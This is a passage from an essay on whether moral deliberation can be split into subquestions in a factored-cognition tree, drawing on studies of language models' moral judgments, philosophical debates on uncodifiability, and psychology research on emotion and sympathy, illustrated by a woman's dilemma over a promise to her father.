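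These results are encouraging for a designer, because the departures from addition were regular enough for a few researchers to find and short enough to write down, and a model that included them predicted as well as the network. The results also complicate the earlier question of how many considerations interact at once. Expressed in the 20 types of character, a contrast such as humans against animals is at least a twenty-way interaction, which no tree could find by testing every group of twenty, but anyone can state it in a few words. The number of interactions a tree has to handle therefore depends partly on the vocabulary its nodes use, and ordinary language already provides a good one.

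We have reasons to expect less success with Mara's case. The website's designers had built the first six contrasts into the dilemmas, so the researchers were partly rediscovering them. The dilemmas also showed every relevant fact on the screen. The method relies on recurring patterns and treats a verdict peculiar to one dilemma as noise. The vote for the dog and the cats probably was noise, but a particularist would expect some cases to be peculiar in a way that matters. Finally, the researchers had millions of verdicts on whole cases to learn from, and nobody has that many on families like Mara's.

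### Models judging people by two acts

Zhang and colleagues built Moral Composition Arena to test whether a language model's verdict on a person follows from its verdicts on the person's separate acts. They collected 229 acts, such as a judge taking bribes to fix cases and a healthcare worker volunteering to treat highly contagious patients in an epidemic. They repeatedly asked each of ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which of two people was morally better, given one act for each. They then paired 20 of the acts to make 160 profiles and asked the same question about people with two acts each. The models made 29,134 choices in all. The acts are described briefly and flatly, which limits the emotional framing that can also sway a model.

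The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, which chess players use. Every act starts at 1,000. If two acts have ratings R₁ and R₂, the system expects the first to win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

After each choice, 32 × (1 − the winner's expected chance of winning) points move from the loser to the winner. That is 16 points when the two have equal ratings, and more when the lower-rated one wins. The profiles were rated in the same way.

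Adding the ratings of a person's two acts explained 73% of the variance in the profile ratings on average, ranging from 56% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80% for Qwen3.5-Flash. But some profiles with equal sums had different ratings. The researchers compared people who had one extreme virtue and one minor wrong with people who had two minor virtues. For example, someone in the first group might have pulled a stranger and a baby from a burning car and once had drinks with a colleague during work hours, while someone in the second might have enforced a rule and given away a spare sandwich. The two groups had almost the same average summed rating (2,119 and 2,120), but the first group's profiles were rated 35 points higher, and they were rated higher in all ten models. Under the Elo formula, a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of the time.

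Profile ratings were also closer together than the sums implied. When two sums differed by 100 points, the profile ratings differed by about 86. To test whether the rating procedure caused this, the researchers ran it on a simulated judge that always adds exactly. The difference came out at 97 points instead of 100, so the procedure accounts for only a small part of the shortfall. Correcting for it raised the models' figure to 89.

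However, the simulated judge treats the Elo ratings as the acts' true values, which may be a mistake. Suppose a model values a rescue at 100, a small kindness at 10 and a small wrong at −10. If it simply adds, a person who did the rescue and the small wrong gets 90, and a person who did two small kindnesses gets 20. But an Elo rating reflects how often an act wins comparisons, and a rescue worth 100 may win no more often than one worth 50. The sum of the ratings would then understate the rescuer's total, and a model that added perfectly would seem to give extra weight to extremes. The researchers dropped acts that had won or lost every comparison, which raised the 35 points to 43, and they allowed for a curved relation between the sums and the profile ratings. Neither check rules out the possibility that the true values are further apart at the extremes than the ratings are.

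Whichever explanation is right, the root of a tree has the same problem. If the nodes below it have only ranked considerations by seriousness, their answers don't show how much more serious one is than another, and adding up the ranks will give too little weight to extreme considerations.

Twenty-five people also compared some of the profiles. On five pairs in which one person had a much higher summed rating, they agreed with the models in 91% of their choices. On five pairs in which one person had an extreme virtue and a minor wrong and the other had two minor virtues, they agreed in 62%, with a 95% interval from 49% to 76%, so people may well be evenly split. The ten models all favoured the same person in each of these pairs. Across all 160 profiles, the models tended to depart from addition on the same profiles, with an average correlation of 0.57 between two models' departures. This weakens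 the case for using roots from different model families to catch each other's mistakes.

The design has two relevant limits. Everyone in the profiles had exactly two acts, and the average of two numbers is half their sum, so the results can't distinguish adding from averaging. The task was also to choose the better of two people, whereas Mara's question is what someone may do.

### Inside a model

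Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for composition in models' internal activity instead of their answers. He used linear probes, simple classifiers that learn to distinguish two kinds of text by finding a direction in the space of a model's internal numbers. He trained six probes on short sentences about care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and 15 more on dilemmas that set two of these against each other. In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony.

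If a model represented such a dilemma only as care plus authority, the dilemma's direction would lie entirely in the plane containing the care and authority directions. On average, only 11.8% of its squared length lay in that plane, compared with 4.4% for pairs of directions unrelated to the dilemma. So the components do contribute, but about 88% of the squared length lies outside the plane, and Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this part represents the conflict itself.

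The 88% is weak evidence for holism. Each pair of values had 20 dilemmas, which left about four to test each probe on. The single-value texts were plain statements and the dilemmas were little stories, so some of the difference is probably stylistic, as he acknowledges. He also derived directions for the six values from a separate published set of vignettes, using another method and a larger model. The two directions for the same value had cosines between 0.07 and 0.21, which means an overlap of less than 5% on the same measure. If two directions for care overlap that little, the direction for a dilemma about care and authority could hardly overlap much more with the directions for those two values, even if the model built it from them. The models were also small, at most about 7 billion parameters. And a probe can show what information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses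 it.

### How a good fit can hide a wrong verdict

Addition predicts most of these judgments well but fails for the loyal liar, the pregnant woman and probably the rescuer. Birnbaum (1976) warned that correlations can be misleading measures of fit. Almost any rule under which each consideration counts for something will correlate with a sum, even if the rule isn't additive.

An additive rule can explain most of the variance in verdicts reached by multiplying, as in the earlier example. Suppose a wise judge measures the force of a promise by multiplying how solemn it was by how freely the person gave it, each on a scale from 0 to 10. If every combination of scores is equally common, the best additive rule is five times the sum of the scores, minus 25. It explains 83% of the variance in the judge's verdicts, more than addition explained in Moral Composition Arena.

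Mara's promise scored 9 for solemnity and 2 for freedom. Multiplying these gives the promise 18, less than the 25 for relief, which favours moving her father. Under the additive rule, the promise gets 30 and relief gets 25, so she may not move him.

The rule's error is the product of how far each score lies from 5. The error is zero for relief, where both scores were 5, and largest when both scores are extreme, as with a solemn promise that someone extracted under pressure. The average fit is so good because few everyday cases are like that. But people don't need a tree of subquestions for everyday cases. They would use one when a very strong consideration meets something that may cancel it.

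A root could therefore match a large random sample of verdicts very well and still fail families like Mara's. A better test, used by Birnbaum and by Zhang and colleagues, is to compare cases whose scores differ individually but have the same sum. For example, a designer could write one version of Mara's case in which she freely gave a casual promise and another in which her father extracted a solemn one, so that both versions have the same total score. If people who read the whole case judge the two versions differently and the root doesn't, the root is adding scores where it should not.

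## Can moral skill be passed on in instructions?

Suppose a test like this shows that Mara's root adds up considerations where a wise reader would not. The designer will probably give it an instruction, such as "Check whether anything cancels a promise before you weigh it", and add another after the next failure. Some philosophers think the list will never be good enough because what a wise person knows about acting well is uncodifiable, meaning that no finite set of rules can state it.

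The idea goes back to Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that generalizations about conduct hold only for the most part. His remark about perception, which Ross quotes, comes from a passage about anger in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle says it is hard to define how angry someone may be, with whom and for how long, before they deserve blame, because this depends on particular facts that a person has to perceive.

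### From Aristotle to "add 2"

John McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, built an argument on Aristotle's view.

1. A kind person reliably recognizes when a situation calls for kindness, and acts for that reason rather than out of habit. This sensitivity is a form of knowledge.
2. If principles could state the knowledge, each right judgment would follow from a principle and the facts, as in a proof.
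3. But however carefully people write down their moral outlook, cases will turn up in which applying the rules mechanically strikes them as wrong, and not necessarily because they have changed their minds.
4. So principles do not capture the knowledge.
5. Someone may object that judgments with no principle behind them can't be consistent, and so can't be knowledge.
6. But even where people do have a formula, the formula alone does not keep them consistent.
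7. So a person can judge consistently, and know what to do, without a principle that anyone could state.

Support for the sixth step comes from an example of Ludwig Wittgenstein's. A pupil learns to "add 2" and correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. Then he writes 1004, 1008, and can't be brought to see that he has made a mistake. Everything he wrote before fits his understanding of the instruction as well as ours. McDowell thinks teachers are still right to expect the next pupil to write 1002 after 1000, but that their confidence rests on a shared human sense of what counts as doing the same thing, not on a mechanism in the pupil's head.

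The argument depends mostly on the third step, and McDowell offers little support for it except that codification should seem implausible "to an unprejudiced eye". The number series removes an objection to uncodifiability but can't establish it, since "add 2" is a good code. A root could send that instruction to a node and expect the right answer, especially since copies of one person share a sense of what counts as the same thing more completely than any teacher and pupil do.

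We have less reason for confidence if the nodes are language models, which learned from human writing but don't share the rest of human life. The models that Libert and colleagues tested sometimes reversed their choices when only the wording of a dilemma changed, which is a little like the pupil who starts continuing the series differently at 1000.

McDowell also denies that the virtues are separate skills. Suppose an act will upset one person, but another person has a right to it. Someone whose kindness was only a matter of sparing people's feelings would get this wrong, so a truly kind person must also be able to tell when a right matters more. McDowell concludes that kindness, fairness and the other virtues are a single sensitivity. Even if he is right, one node could still judge kindness and another fairness, because the node judging kindness is a whole person who understands fairness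 too. But that person will go wrong if the root sends the facts about feelings and leaves out the fact about the right.

McDowell's view of weighing is harder to fit into a tree of subquestions. According to McDowell, when a brave person faces a danger that she ought to face, the risk is "silenced", which means that it gives her no reason at all to run away, rather than a reason that others outweigh. Suppose a cheap care home would leave Mara more to inherit. A node asked what she would gain from the move would report the money, and a virtuous root would give it no weight. The designer could add the instruction "Ignore inheritances", but that would be bad advice in a case where a daughter would be homeless without the money.

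### Is there a pattern to learn?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that our ability to learn moral words shows that there are moral principles. They start from how our moral verdicts change as we learn plain facts about a case. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. Then we hear that breaking it saved a life and think it was right, until we hear that many more people died as a result.

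The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the rest of the argument. Two things can differ morally only if they also differ in some plain fact, so in principle there is a list of all the combinations of facts that make an act right. The list may be endless, and nobody could learn it item by item. But people learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and apply it to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that the items on the list must have something in common that learners pick up, and a statement of what they have in common would be a moral principle.

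Their common feature may be rather odd. Wittgenstein thought that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Suppose there are just four games. The first and second share feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3. Jackson and his colleagues would say that all four share the feature "F1 or F2 or F3".

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, accepts that this is less trivial than "being one of these four games", but he presses an objection from Jay Garfield. Human minds are limited, so a pattern that people can pick up should be short and clear. Somebody should then have stated it by now, but hardly anyone has even tried to for games. Jackson and his colleagues could answer that people pick up patterns they can't put into words, but Tsu thinks they would then need to explain how.

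Dancy, in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), denies that people's ability to learn right from wrong shows that they learn principles. He thinks they may instead learn which features are typical, an idea he takes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. Birds typically fly and have feathers and wings. Penguins can't fly and some chicks have no feathers, but both have enough of the typical features for us to call them birds. People might recognize right acts in the same way.

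This may not avoid patterns. If a bird needs at least three out of five typical features, then every bird has at least one of the ten possible sets of three, and "this set or that set or ..." is the kind of pattern that Jackson and his colleagues described. Dancy needs the list of typical features to be open-ended, or "enough" to be a matter of judgment that can't be reduced to a number.

McDowell had already explained how people could learn without a formula. A pupil sees what to do in a few cases and hears some talk about why. If the pupil then had to work out a universal formula that the teacher can't state, learning would require an amazing guess. McDowell thinks teaching more likely changes which similarities the pupil notices. This also helps with a worry that Benedict Smith (2011) raises in *Perception and the myth of the moral given*, about how people could pass moral knowledge on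 to children if nobody can put it into principles. Paul Churchland points out in *Rules* that young chimpanzees, wolves and lions learn to respect the order of their group without a language in which to state it.

The word "uncodifiable" can therefore cover three different claims.

| Claim | What would count against it | What it would mean for a tree |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern links plain facts to right verdicts | The fact that people can learn moral words, if Jackson and his colleagues are right | No instructions could be complete, however long |
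| There is a pattern, but no short statement of it | A page of rules that matched wise people's verdicts on new cases | Nodes would need to have the skill already |
| Nobody can learn to judge well from examples | A person or model that has done so | Distillation could not pass on the team's moral skill |

Particularists such as Dancy accept that people learn from examples. Trained models support this view, because a neural network can learn to classify new cases correctly without anyone giving it a rule. The network that Agrawal and colleagues trained on decisions about driverless cars is a modest example, because it learned to predict what people choose, whether or not they choose well.

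Training a model on moral judgments does not prove that what it learned can be stated briefly. A small language model might have 7 billion parameters, which take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. A node that reads 250 words a minute can read about 22 kilobytes in fifteen minutes, so it would need more than 600,000 sittings to read all the parameters, and it could not interpret them. Most of them have little to do with morality, but nobody has turned the rest into a page of instructions. For the driverless cars, researchers restated nearly everything the network had learned as a few features and exceptions. So moral skill can be stated briefly for some topics, but it is an open question whether it can be for conflicts like Mara's.

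Testing models does not settle whether there is a pattern at all, either. A model is a finite program, so if one gave the same verdict as a wise person in every possible case, that program would be the pattern. But testers can check only finitely many cases, and a model that matched the wise person in all of them could still diverge in the next, as Wittgenstein's pupil did when he added 2 correctly up to 1000 and then began adding 4.

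Jackson and his colleagues could be right about the pattern without helping Mara's root much, because the root needs guidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes principles that explain why acts are right from principles that guide people. It compares this with the stock market, where "buy low and sell high" may explain success but is useless as advice.

Incomplete advice may still be better than none. A review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises the possibility that ordinary people might do best with a simple public code even if particularism is true. Dancy resists this, and compares principles to crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need and that may lead her into error. But a node with fifteen minutes and one paragraph to read is poorly placed to do without principles.

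The lack of a short statement may not be unique to morality. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that no non-evaluative description fully captures what evaluative words apply to, but that this has general causes unrelated to evaluation. If so, a tree that plans a transit system has the same difficulty with ordinary words, and a holist has to explain why moral words should cause more trouble.

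### The skill a node already has

In HCH, the root doesn't have to explain what a promise is, because every node already knows. McDowell says that anyone who teaches a moral outlook has to give examples followed by "and so on" and rely on the hearer to catch on. An HCH node's hearer is a copy of the speaker, so no one could be better placed to catch on. If the person being copied has moral skill that no one can put into words, each node has it too.

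The question is harder when that person lacks the skill. *Intuition*, Harth's essay on hidden thinking, gives examples of the brain producing a result without the person seeing how. You catch a ball without knowing how your brain worked out where it would land. You read "8 × 5" and "forty" comes to mind. A mathematician feels sure that a conjecture is true two minutes before she finds a short proof, so the proof can't have been what made her sure. Harth thinks people call a result intuition when they can't explain it afterwards, and that intuition isn't a separate way of thinking.

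Harth uses "primitives" to mean the computations that a brain can run without its owner's conscious involvement. They are indivisible only from the owner's point of view. Most people have one for catching balls, and a professional chess player has many for sensing how promising a position is.

Rohin Shah offered the mathematician Ramanujan as a hard case for factored cognition. As Shah tells the story, Ramanujan asked himself what the answer to a difficult problem should be, and thought it should be a continued fraction. He then asked himself which continued fraction, and had the answer. Shah says that such "magic flashes of intuition" don't sound very decomposable. On Harth's account, Ramanujan was thinking in the ordinary way, but his brain could do in one hidden step what most people couldn't do in a month.

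This makes intuition less mysterious but no easier to split. A tree can either help its human develop new primitives or manage with the existing ones. New primitives generally come from talent and long experience. Harth mentions the popular figure of 10,000 hours for mastering a field, which is probably not literally true but would amount to 40,000 fifteen-minute sessions. A large tree has plenty of sessions, but each belongs to a different copy of the human, so no copy gets more than fifteen minutes of practice. The tree therefore gains little unless written notes can carry experience from one copy to the next.

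Harth accepts that a node may learn a little as it works, and that designers can start with a human who is already an expert. But the expert won't acquire many new primitives. Distillation partly changes this by training a model to do in one step what took the team a hundred. That is rather like acquiring a primitive, but the training answers contain only what the team could already work out.

Several philosophers describe moral wisdom as a skill that takes this kind of experience. Aristotle observed that young people can be good at geometry but don't seem to have practical wisdom, because wisdom concerns particular situations and they haven't met enough of them. Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading virtue ethicist, says there are youthful mathematical geniuses but rarely, if ever, youthful moral ones, and she expects any good ethical theory to explain why.

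Ramanujan is an imperfect model for a wise person. His gift showed early, and other mathematicians could test his formulas by trying to prove them, which no one can do with moral verdicts. McDowell thinks that in hard cases arguments fall short of proof, and people end up saying "But don't you see?" If an unusually gifted node told Mara's root that the promise no longer bound her, and couldn't say why, the root would have to trust it or judge the matter itself. A tree could send a mathematician's intuitions to other nodes to check, so it would find them much easier to use than a moral expert's.

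Moral experts may be better at explaining themselves than this suggests. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), Julia Annas compares virtue with practical skills such as playing the piano. She thinks a skill differs from a knack because the learner wants to understand what she is doing, and the expert can give reasons for what he does. If so, a wise node could tell the root a good deal. However, the explanations are meant for a learner who is also practising. Hursthouse similarly thinks each virtue supplies an instruction, such as "Do what is honest", but people can follow it only if they already have some idea of what honesty requires.

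### What has to go into words

Skill can stay inside a node, but facts about the case have to travel between nodes. Suppose the root has read Mara's pages and writes this summary for the f1 node:

> Mara promised her father that she would never put him in a care home. He asked for the promise in hospital and refused an operation until she made it. He was frightened. He later turned down a place in sheltered housing because he was relying on her. He now has dementia. How binding is the promise?

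This is a good summary because it includes the two facts that most affect how binding the promise is. The node can understand them without a rule, since the word "frightened" will suggest much the same things to the node as it did to the root.

Now suppose Mara wrote half a page about that evening. Her father asked the surgeon the same question four times and wouldn't let go of her sleeve. His mother had died in a home where, he said, nobody came when she called. The next morning he told Mara he was sorry for making such a fuss, and he never mentioned the promise again.

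Without these details, the f1 node can't check the word "frightened", which is the root's conclusion. Another reader might have decided that he was bullying her. The details about his mother also suggest what he feared. If he mainly wanted not to be left calling for help, a good home might fulfill the purpose of the promise while breaking its wording, but nothing in the summary would lead the node to consider this.

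Asking the node to list its conditions helps only a little. If the list includes a release from the promise, the node that looks for one will find an apology for making a fuss. Judging whether the apology was a release, politeness or just embarrassment takes some knowledge of the man, and a node searching for the words "I release you" would miss that it might be a release.

The root could attach the half page, which takes a couple of minutes to read. McDowell gives another reason to think this would work, since he accepts that a skilful description can bring someone to see a situation rightly. Knowledge that can't be codified can still be communicated, so a node with no rule to send can send a description instead, whether it is asking or answering.

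But choosing the description takes the same skill as judging the case. A root will attach this half page only if it has already seen that the evening in hospital matters and roughly why. Otherwise it will write "He was worried about the operation", and the f1 node will reason carefully from that. The f1 node's answer therefore partly reflects what the root already thought about the promise, so the root shouldn't treat it as a second opinion.

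Deep trees make this worse, because every level writes a new summary. If each handover preserves nine-tenths of what matters, only 53% is left after three handovers down the tree and three back up. The real figure may be much better or worse, and pointers to the original pages would improve it.

The root could also have a second node read Mara's pages and write its own summary. If one summary described a frightened man and the other a bully, the root would know it had to read about the evening itself. In HCH, though, the second writer is a copy of the first, so if both wrote "frightened", that would be only weak evidence that he was.

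## Do short, detached deliberations lose the moral emotions?

The half page about the evening in hospital may stir emotion as well as inform the f1 node. Someone who reads that Mara's father wouldn't let go of her sleeve will probably feel sorry for him, and this may affect how binding the promise seems. "He was frightened" will move most readers much less. A holist can argue that compassion, guilt and indignation help people see what matters and how much. If so, a node that has a few minutes and an abstract question will judge badly, even if all its facts are correct.

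Suppose the root sends the f4 node this question: "A ten-year-old boy has missed 23 days of school this term because his mother is caring for her father. What is he losing, and what does she owe him?" In Mara's own account, the boy also now sleeps in his clothes so he can get up quickly when his grandfather wanders at night.

Pity for the boy could guide the node's attention. A reader moved by the clothes may wonder who looks after him at night, and realize that he is exhausted and doing an adult's job as well as falling behind at school. Pity could also be evidence. An experienced nurse who feels uneasy about a patient has a reason to examine him, even if she can't yet say what is wrong, and a wise reader's alarm about the boy may likewise give her a reason to look into his situation. But pity can also lead to mistakes. A reader may give the boy more weight than his grandfather just because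 Mara described his nights so well.

How much a tree loses without pity depends on what pity mostly does. If pity only guides attention, a good checklist could get a node to ask about the boy's nights. If pity is evidence of how serious his situation is, a list of facts may not replace it. If pity mostly causes mistakes, the tree's judgments are better without it.

Guilt is different, because no node can feel guilty about a promise it didn't make. It can only read that Mara feels guilty and decide what that shows. But a wise person who reads the whole case is in the same position, so the tree loses nothing here by comparison with J(x).

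### Judging without the feeling

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six people with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that people need to generate emotions normally, especially social ones. The patients chose the greater total welfare unusually often when a dilemma set the welfare of several people against an act that most people find horrible.

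The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage typically differ from other people only when the dilemma involves seriously injuring someone with their own hands. In those cases they decide faster, and their skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal, responds less. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people with stronger skin responses to these dilemmas are less willing to endorse the harm. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* notes that patients with other frontal injuries, or with a dementia that affects the frontal lobes, also tend towards the utilitarian answer. So emotion probably influences these verdicts rather than just accompanying them.

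It is debatable whether the patients judge worse, since a utilitarian would say that they judge better. But the review also found that they rely mostly on outcomes and neglect intentions, so they judge attempted and accidental harms abnormally, and fewer people would welcome that. If Mara's root did this, it might give no weight to whether her father was bullying her or terrified when he refused the operation. However, the review suggests that these patients have trouble with any information removed from what they currently perceive, so missing emotion may not explain all their mistakes.

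Damage to the hippocampus has the opposite effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with this damage approved of the utilitarian options less often than healthy people and were more emotionally aroused. Hippocampal damage impairs memory and often the ability to picture a scene in detail, so a strong feeling may not require a detailed mental picture. This is mildly encouraging for nodes that have little to read.

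These patients show that losing emotion can change a verdict. But a node in HCH is a healthy person who can feel pity if the question gives her something to pity, so none of the patients is a good model for one. To know whether an abstract question removes the emotion, we need studies of healthy readers.

### One girl or three million children

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 to fill in a survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others had only figures, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. In the first study, with 121 people, half also read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals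 than to statistics. These were the average donations.

| | No lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Figures | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson reduced donations to Rokia without increasing donations to the millions. In another study, with 159 people, participants gave an average of $2.38 after reading Rokia's story alone and $1.43 when the story included the figures. In the last study, people who had just done arithmetic problems gave less to Rokia than people who had described their feelings about words such as "baby". The exercise made no difference to donations made in response to the figures.

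This should worry a designer who asks nodes for scores from −10 to 10, because scoring a boy's needs is a bit like doing arithmetic before reading about him. The node might even feel pity and then set it aside. In the first study, the lesson did not significantly change how upset or sympathetic people reported feeling. But feelings and donations correlated at 0.55 among people who read about Rokia without the lesson, and at 0.34 among those who had the lesson first. Small and colleagues suggest people may have decided their feelings were less relevant to how much they should give. But with only about 30 people in each group, the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance.

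Most later attempts to replicate the main result have failed. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, found no evidence that people respond more to an identified victim. FORRT, an online record of replications, gives their 95% interval for the effect on its page on *Sympathy and callousness*. The interval runs from 0 to 0.3% of the variance left after other factors, compared with 6% in the original paper's first study. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, tested 2,003 Americans online and found no difference in willingness to contribute between one identified and one unidentified victim.

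Some studies do find an effect. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people gave more to identified victims when in a bad mood, but not when in a good one. In *Stimulating Influenza Vaccination via Prosocial Motives*, nearly 3,000 people read about flu. Those who read about a particular victim felt 0.37 standard deviations more sympathy than those who read general information, but were only 0.15 standard deviations more inclined to donate to an unrelated cause. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports several experiments in which identifying a victim increased emotion without increasing willingness to donate, and one in which it decreased willingness.

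So a story seems to change what people feel more reliably than what they do. The deliberator at node f4 would probably feel more for the boy after reading about him sleeping in his clothes, but we have much weaker evidence that the feeling would change the answer. Giving away part of $5 is also quite different from deciding what a mother owes her son.

### Is haste or abstraction to blame?

The objection is that nodes are both hurried and detached, but hurry and detachment may have opposite effects. Many psychologists think moral judgment involves a fast process and a slow one, and some link emotion to the fast one. If they are right, a short budget should favour emotion.

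*A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, a set of lecture notes, describes an experiment by Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014) on dilemmas about killing some people to save others. Time pressure led people to give fewer utilitarian answers when the killing would save relatively few, but made no difference when it would save the most. Suter and Hertwig (2011) found that in dilemmas with a strong conflict, people who had to answer quickly were less willing to endorse harming someone for the greater good, but Tinghög and colleagues (2016) found that time pressure had no effect on moral judgments.

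Neither result supports the idea that haste removes moral emotion. The deadlines in such experiments are usually seconds long, and fifteen minutes is enough time to feel sorry for a boy. The objector should therefore blame abstraction. A person at a node who reads only "missed 23 days of school" will feel little, however much time they have, because they have read so little about him.

However, some sympathy takes time. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* predicts that emotion will feature in both processes, and Small and colleagues describe a study that may be an example. In it, Skitka and colleagues (2002) asked people which patients with AIDS deserved subsidized drugs. When a second task distracted participants, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients they blamed for catching the disease. Without the second task, liberals helped those patients as much as other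 patients.

Hurried nodes might therefore miss the feelings that take time to develop. Pity for Mara's son comes at once. Her brother, who insists on the promise and does none of the caring, seems merely selfish at first, and a node would need longer to wonder whether he is frightened of watching his father decline.

### Models that respond to screams

If the nodes are language models, it matters for the root's answer whether a detail that would rightly move a compassionate person also changes the model's answer. Nobody has to settle whether the models feel anything. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested this with 22 models, the newest of which, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025.

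Each of their 302 scenarios offers two actions, one of which breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers wrote up to three variations of each scenario. One spells out the good consequences of breaking the rule, such as preventing further crimes. Another adds vivid suffering, such as a recording of the hostages' terrified screams. The third replaces the strangers with someone close, so that the hostages become "your family". The models answered each version 60 times, with varied question wording and option order.

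Nearly all the models broke the rule more often in the variations, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, consequences had the largest effect, then suffering, then closeness. The researchers also gave 20 of the scenarios to 132 people and told them to go with their gut. The order was reversed for these people. The table gives the average increase in rule-breaking, in percentage points.

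| What the variation adds | People | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good consequences | 8.3 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Vivid suffering | 10.5 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| A close relationship | 12.2 | 4.7 | 3.3 |

The comparison is rough, because the people saw only a small sample of the scenarios. The 95% intervals for the three human figures also overlap heavily (4 to 13, 4 to 18 and 5 to 19), so people may not respond most to closeness. Telling people to go with their gut may also have favoured suffering and closeness over consequences. Still, letting a model reason at length seems to make little difference to how much these details sway it. Qwen3-8B, the only other model tested both ways, responded about as much to suffering and closeness with reasoning as without.

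A more serious problem for a tree is that the models and the people responded to different cases. For each model, the researchers ranked the 20 scenarios by how much the added detail changed its answers, and correlated this ranking with the one for people. With 20 scenarios, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance. Only two of the 22 models reached that for vivid suffering and one for closeness, roughly as many as chance would produce.

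Some cases show the mismatch. When a scenario about banning a controversial user from a social media platform mentioned "sleepless nights and anxiety", some GPT and Claude models reversed their answers. In scenarios about assisted death, vivid descriptions of agony affected people's judgments but had little effect on most models' answers. Many models also gave close relationships less weight than people do, which could matter for a question about what a mother owes her son.

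Sauter and Schirmer could not tell whether the shifts were improvements. The emotional details always described suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, so a model swayed by any sad story would look just as sensitive as one that understood the case. They also had no control condition with irrelevant details. Kilov and colleagues added an unrelated emotional story in their 2026 study, and the models' lists of relevant features changed little, but the study tested only what the models noticed, not their verdicts.

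A designer could adjust a model's sensitivity to suffering directly. For Llama-3.1-8B, Sauter and Schirmer subtracted the model's internal activity on the plain scenarios from its activity on the emotional ones, and averaged the differences to get a direction. Adding this direction while the model was answering made it respond more strongly to suffering, and subtracting it made it respond less strongly. These adjustments lowered its scores on general tests by about 1 to 3 percentage points. But the designer would then have to decide how much a boy's exhaustion should sway the f4 node, which is a large part of what the node was supposed to judge.

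### What to send the node about Mara's son

The obvious way to answer the objection is to send f4 the story instead of a summary. Mara's paragraph about her son takes less than a minute to read. It includes a fact that the summary left out, and it gives the reader something to feel.

But other nodes will have their own stories. The f4 node reads about the boy and pities him, while the f1 node reads about the hospital and pities his grandfather. Each reports that the claim of the person it pities is urgent, without having felt pity for the other. Someone who reads all of Mara's pages pities both, and may find that each feeling tempers the other. The root could do the same by reading both passages before weighing the answers. This would take only a few minutes in Mara's case, but no root could do it for every family affected by a national policy on dementia care.

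More time helps f4 only if f4 also has more to read. With another hour but only the root's two sentences, it would imagine an average ten-year-old in more detail. If it also had Mara's pages, it might have time for the slower kind of sympathy.

Or a designer could welcome the detachment. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what other people feel is a poor moral guide. He compares empathy to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves the rest in the dark, and says it favours people who are near, attractive or like us. On this view, f4 should work out what missing 23 days of school does to a child, and how much a move would help, without being swayed by the clothes.

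Bloom's argument is strongest for the national policy, where a few vividly described families could outweigh thousands that nobody has described. It is weaker for Mara, whose question mainly concerns three people, though the one described best still has an unfair advantage. Bloom also recommends compassion, by which he means caring about people and wanting them to do well without sharing their distress, so his argument does not support an indifferent node. The detail about the clothes is touching, but it is also a fact about the boy's nights, and a node that left it out to stay calm would be discarding information that Bloom would want it to use.

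The root can find out which of these a detail is mostly doing by sending the summary to one f4 node and the story to another. Suppose the first replies that the boy is falling behind and needs a tutor, and the second that he can't go on living like this. The root can then ask the second node what in the story led to its answer. If it answers that the boy is on call every night, the root can add that plain fact to the summary and ask a third node. If the third node agrees with the second, pity mattered because it drew attention to the fact, and the rest of the tree doesn't need the feeling.

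If the third node still thinks a tutor would be enough, the second node's alarm is either evidence of something the fact leaves out or a mistake caused by good writing. The root could try a version that describes the grandfather's distress just as vividly and see whether the alarm about the boy remains. If it does, vividness alone probably didn't cause it. But the root would still have to decide how far to trust a feeling that the node couldn't explain.

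## What has happened when people and models worked through subquestions?

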